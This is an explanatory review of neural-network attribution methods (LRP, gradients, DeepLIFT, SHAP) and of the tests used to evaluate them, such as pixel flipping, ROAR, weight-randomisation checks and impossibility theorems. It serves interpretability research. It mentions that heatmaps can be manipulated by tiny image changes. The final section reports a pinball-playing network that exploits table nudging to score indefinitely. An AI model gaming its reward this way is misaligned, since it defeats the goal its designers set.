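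The first is the saliency map of Mørch and colleagues, which is in the gradients group. Its formula contains slopes, but the saliency measures a change in the training error, so unlike the gradient it depends on the correct answers. Samek and Müller repeated this grouping in 2019, when they cited the 1995 paper as sensitivity analysis, which they described as explaining a change in the prediction. The saliency map fits better under a question about the data from their own 2017 tutorial, which dimensions of the data are most relevant for the task, because the brain maps were meant to answer something close to it. Samek and Müller began the tutorial with this question and two others, about a prediction and about the model, but continued with only the other two.

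Prediction difference analysis has a different problem. It isn't a decomposition in the Berlin group's sense, because its scores need not add up to the prediction. If one always replaces a missing input with zero and measures the output instead of the log-odds, the method becomes occlusion, whose scores in the table above don't add up to the output. Moving prediction difference analysis to the local perturbations family in 2019 corrected the classification.

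DeepLIFT was grouped with the gradient methods in 2018, presumably because it uses the chain rule. But it doesn't use the slopes of the nonlinear functions, and its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, which makes it a decomposition by the ordinary definition.

Moving DeepLIFT alone wouldn't solve the problem, since integrated gradients also satisfies that definition, and so does gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. Moving all three would produce something much closer to the 2017 tree, with slopes in one branch and shares of the output in the other. That division holds up better in the test on the example network than the one that replaced it, but it still has no place for occlusion, whose scores are neither slopes nor shares.

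### Who drew the lines?

Samek, Montavon and Müller helped invent LRP, and the 2018 grouping suited it. Their objection that sensitivity analysis doesn't explain the score itself applies to the squared gradient but not to integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, though a reader who sees all three under "gradients" could easily assume it does. In the later review, LRP became the only family named after a single method. Samek and colleagues acknowledge there that they present "a slightly biased point of view" and often draw on their own work.

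None of this shows that they meant to favour LRP. They put Müller's own 2010 work under gradients and PatternAttribution, which he co-wrote, under optimisation. Binder, another inventor of LRP, sorts the methods quite differently in *XAI beyond looking at heatmaps* (2022). He treats decomposition as the common aim of many methods, which all try to approximate f(x) as a sum of one score per input. He then divides them into the Shapley value, which he describes as exhaustive occlusion, and "linearizations", which include gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME, Grad-CAM and LRP. He introduces LRP as one of several modified gradients. This division fits the table of scores well, except that LIME with equal weights matches the Shapley value there and not the other linearizations. Binder adds that "no method rules them all" and that there are as many definitions of explanation as there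 are questions.

Recent papers from elsewhere haven't settled on one scheme either. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) sorts methods into two broad families: perturbation-based methods, such as LIME and SHAP, and gradient-based methods. This split does surprisingly well on the example network. Removing x1 switches off the second hidden unit, so LIME, the Shapley value and occlusion reflect this change, while the gradient at (3, 1) doesn't. But the gradient-based family still includes methods that score the two inputs 9 and 9, and methods that score them 9 and −3.

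*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also keeps perturbation separate, and puts plain gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT in one family because they are fast and assume a differentiable model. It is doubtful that LRP assumes this, since its basic rule contains no derivatives. The real common feature of the three methods is a backward pass.

*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) makes the opposite choice, comparing methods by the object they explain and the question they answer. Gradients measure local sensitivity, path methods accumulate sensitivity from a baseline, and LRP, DeepLIFT and SHAP divide a prediction into contributions. This groups DeepLIFT with the decompositions, where it seems to belong, judging by its scores. Integrated gradients is not in that group, even though its scores add up in the same way, so the distinction between accumulating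 and dividing again seems to depend on the procedure rather than the answer.

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give each method several labels instead of placing it in one family. They describe a method by its scope (one prediction or the whole model), by whether it works for any model or only for certain types, and by whether it is applied after training or built into the model. These labels help with choosing a method, because someone who can only run a model can rule out every method that needs access to its layers. But methods with the same labels can produce scores that mean different things. A squared gradient and a basic LRP score, for example, both explain one prediction of a trained network, and both require access to its internals. To tell them apart, one would need a further label for whether a score is a slope, a share of the output or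 the effect of a removal.

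## How were explanations tested, and what did the tests find?

Researchers can rarely check a heatmap against a correct one, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on. Most tests are therefore indirect. Researchers can remove the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest, scramble the network's weights or change the input slightly. A method that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another.

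### Removing the most relevant pixels first

Pixel flipping tests a heatmap by removing parts of the image in order of relevance and recording how fast the class score falls. Bach and colleagues had used it on black-and-white digits, where removing a pixel meant flipping its value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to photographs. They divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and sorted the regions by relevance. They then replaced the top region with random colours, followed by the next, and so on for L steps. If x0 is the original image and xk is the image after k replacements, the result is

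AOPC = average over images of [Σ (f(x0) − f(xk))] / (L + 1)

where the sum runs from k = 0 to L. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger value means that the score fell sooner.

In the example network at (3, 1), where inputs are removed by setting them to zero, removing x1 and then x2 takes the output from 6 to 1 and then to 0. The AOPC is (0 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 3.67. Removing x2 first takes the output from 6 to 9 and then to 0, so the AOPC is (0 − 3 + 6) / 3 = 1. The basic LRP rule and the z-plus rule differ on whether x2 supports the output, but both rank x1 first. Pixel flipping tests only the order of the scores, so both rules get 3.67.

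Samek and colleagues compared LRP, sensitivity analysis and the deconvnet on 5,040 images from each of three data sets: SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes, and ILSVRC2012, a set of ImageNet photographs. They replaced 100 regions of each image, or 15.7% of its area. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three data sets, and the deconvnet came second. Sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order on SUN397, but clearly better for the first steps on MIT Places. The same network, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients were unreliable on images from other data sets.

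All five researchers had co-written the original LRP paper, though they used networks that other people had trained and kept the LRP settings from that paper without tuning them. The choice of methods compared with LRP is a bigger weakness because, as in the film-review test of Arras and colleagues, the sensitivity maps had no sign and the test left out gradient times input.

They also counted it in LRP's favour that its heatmaps compressed into smaller image files, about 154 kilobytes against roughly 165 for the deconvnet and 180 for sensitivity analysis. This shows that the LRP heatmaps were simpler, but not that they were better explanations, since a blank heatmap would compress even more.

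### Retraining after removal

A photograph full of random squares is unlike the training data, so a falling score may reflect the damage more than the lost information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived.

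The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark makes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the heatmaps are good, the accuracy should be low. The tests used ImageNet and collections of bird and food photographs, with five training runs per setting.

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order and no better than an edge filter, which ignores the network. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the slopes of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. At (2.01, 1) in the example network, about half the copies have a slope of −3 for x2 and the rest have a slope of 1. SmoothGrad gives −1 because the slopes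 partly cancel, while SmoothGrad-Squared gives 5 and VarGrad gives 4. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP.

They could not say why the two variants did so well, but noticed that both removed whole objects instead of scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, offer another explanation, that ROAR is biased towards blurry heatmaps. They found that processing finished heatmaps often improved the ROAR results, even though the processing used neither the network nor the data and so could not add information about the network. The same bias appeared in ROAD, a variant of the benchmark.

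Tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fit this explanation. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's new method, but the two performed similarly once the researchers smoothed their own heatmaps. With integrated gradients, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports good results for Grad-CAM and poor ones for integrated gradients. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are always coarse, so the bias may partly explain these results.

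*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the removed pixels as a clue. If they trace the outline of a bird, the network may recognise the bird from the shape of the gap. This might explain how a heatmap can do worse than a random ordering of the pixels.

A more basic problem is that ROAR evaluates a newly trained network, not the one that produced the heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial data set of 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. They rank the other twelve as most important, which they call the worst possible ranking. When they remove those twelve without retraining, accuracy falls quickly, so the bad ranking looks good. If they retrain, accuracy stays level until they begin removing the informative features.

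But their formula also adds one shared source of noise to all 16 features. The best linear model uses the twelve uninformative features to cancel that noise, like the suppressor in the brain recordings, so the original model does depend on them. The retrained model still performs well without them because it can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. ROAR correctly shows that the twelve features carry no information about the label, but the test without retraining better shows which features the original model depends on.

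### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that stays the same when the network's weights change can't be explaining what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues based two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

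The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Nie and colleagues had predicted this for guided backpropagation.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Both methods multiply by the image, so the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. The old and new heatmaps still ranked the pixels similarly by absolute value, but when the signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the example network, changing the output weights from 1 and 2 to −1 and −2 would change gradient times input from (9, −3) to (−9, 3), but a heatmap of absolute values would look the same.

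Binder, Samek and other developers of LRP replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the first test, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test that blurred the regions each method marked as most relevant in 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

First, noisy heatmaps score well on the test. A common measure of similarity between heatmaps depends on how they vary together, so two unrelated patterns of noise count as very different. A method that returned new random numbers each time would get close to the best possible score. Gradient heatmaps of deep networks are also noisy, which gives them an advantage unrelated to their faithfulness.

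The second reason is that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change above them can make the grass relevant. Units with large activations also tend to remain important. At (3, 1), the hidden units of the example network have activations of 4 and 1. If we draw new output weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, the first unit still makes the larger contribution about 84% of the time. In residual networks, some of the signal bypasses the scrambled layer, so the output may change little.

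Binder and his co-authors conclude that the test can show whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but guided backpropagation still has a problem. Blurring the main object in a photograph lowers the chosen class's score for almost any method, so a heatmap can do well on Binder et al.'s own test by finding the object, even if it would look the same for another class. The same doubt applies to LRP rules with positive shares, whose heatmaps converge to a fixed pattern.

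The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks to recognise different objects, such as a digit or a shape, in images containing more than one. The gradient and guided backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label, and both passed the test. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to heatmaps from a new vision transformer and reports that they change markedly when the weights are random.

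### Shifted inputs and altered images

The opposite test is to change something that should *not* affect the explanation. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues add a constant to all the input data in a way that does not affect the model. They require the explanation to stay the same, which they call input invariance, and find that many methods violate this requirement.

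Suppose that we add 1 to both inputs of the example network and adjust the biases to compensate:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − 2x2 + 1)

The input (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), but the output is still 6 and the gradient is still (3, −3). Gradient times input changes from (9, −3) to (12, −6). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero changes from (9, −3) to about (10.67, −6.67), but returns to (9, −3) if the baseline also moves to (1, 1). The failure comes from treating zero as special, although it marks a different point on each scale, as it does in Celsius and kelvins. A programmer who rescales pixels from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 could change a heatmap this way without noticing.

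A heatmap can also be changed on purpose. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) shows that a barely visible change to an image can turn its heatmap into almost any chosen picture, while all the class probabilities stay nearly the same. This is the reverse of the panda example, where a small change altered the class. The paper relates the curvature of the network's output to how much a heatmap can change. In the example network, all the curvature is at the kinks, such as the one between (2.01, 1) and (1.99, 1), where the gradient-times-input scores jump while the output barely changes.

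The altered heatmap may still be correct, since the slopes are different at the new point. But an inspector should not treat heatmaps as proof if both they and the images come from a company with something to hide.

### What complete scores cannot tell

Tests on particular networks can't rule out that a better method might pass them all. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the same score it would get if its function were the whole model.

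They consider a user who wants to know what happens near the input, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. If the model depends on only one feature, completeness and linearity imply that its score must equal f(x) minus the baseline output, so the score can't depend on what the function does between the baseline and the input. The table shows four functions of a single input, each of which a small ReLU network can compute, with a baseline of zero.

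| Function | Score at x = 3 | Slope at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 |
| 2x − 3 max(0, x − 2) | 3 | −1 |
| 1.5x − 1.5 max(0, x − 2) | 3 | 0 |
| −1.5x + 4.5 max(0, x − 2) | 0 | 3 |

The first three functions have the same score, but raising x raises the first, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. The fourth has a score of zero but the steepest slope. People do use scores to judge whether a feature has an effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on its measure of patient survival.

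The theorem holds under two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-zero baseline usually does. The possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple linear pieces further away, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better trade-off between correct detections and false alarms than guessing.

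This result covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks than on the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular data sets. No method did much better than guessing on the three image data sets, but those experiments tested single pixels, and few people would use a heatmap to learn about a single pixel.

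LRP is not formally covered, because its scores depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. But it has the same difficulty, since the z-plus rule gives x2 a score of 1 at (3, 1), where raising x2 lowers the output.

Some questions do have reliable answers. If the model is linear, any of these methods will do, and for a small enough change the gradient is always right. For larger changes, one can simply run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues assume a limit L on how steep the model can be, and ask whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. Testing n random values finds such an effect with a probability of at least

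1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels, such as a watermark on an X-ray, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple functions if some features are correlated, and suggests scoring groups of features instead. In the example network, the two inputs could keep their individual scores of 9 and 1, and the pair could have a third score of −4, for a total of 6.

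### Does any family lead?

No family of methods ranks first in all of these tests, and the same method can rank near the top in one and near the bottom in another.

| Test | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, 2015 | LRP | Sensitivity analysis |
| ROAR, 2018 | SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | Gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation |
| Random weights, 2018 | Gradient, Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation |
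| Blurring relevant regions, 2022 | LRP, guided backpropagation | Gradient, integrated gradients |
| Small changes in tables, 2022 | Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME (in some cases) | SHAP, integrated gradients |

LRP won both of the tests in the table that LRP's developers ran, and both used removal without retraining. Tests also gave conflicting results for AttnLRP and LRP with constant attention weights, so the choice of test matters even within one family of methods. It therefore makes more sense to choose a test that resembles the intended use than to look for the best method overall.

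### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

Explanations are often meant to show whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local features of an image. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The LRP heatmaps for the neural network marked the horse and rider, but those for the older classifier marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

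Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but had almost no effect on the neural network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". This is better evidence than any of the benchmark scores, because the edits independently confirmed a specific fault that the heatmap had suggested.

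The neural network also had a fault, which people had missed when they looked through its heatmaps. It required square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to identify aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the fault by clustering the heatmaps with spectral relevance analysis. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

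They also examined a network that had learned to play a pinball video game better than people. Its heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. When the researchers watched those parts of the game, they saw that the network moved the ball next to a switch and then kept nudging the table, so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch and scored indefinitely. The game's software allowed this, but a real pinball machine would have detected the nudging and ended the turn.
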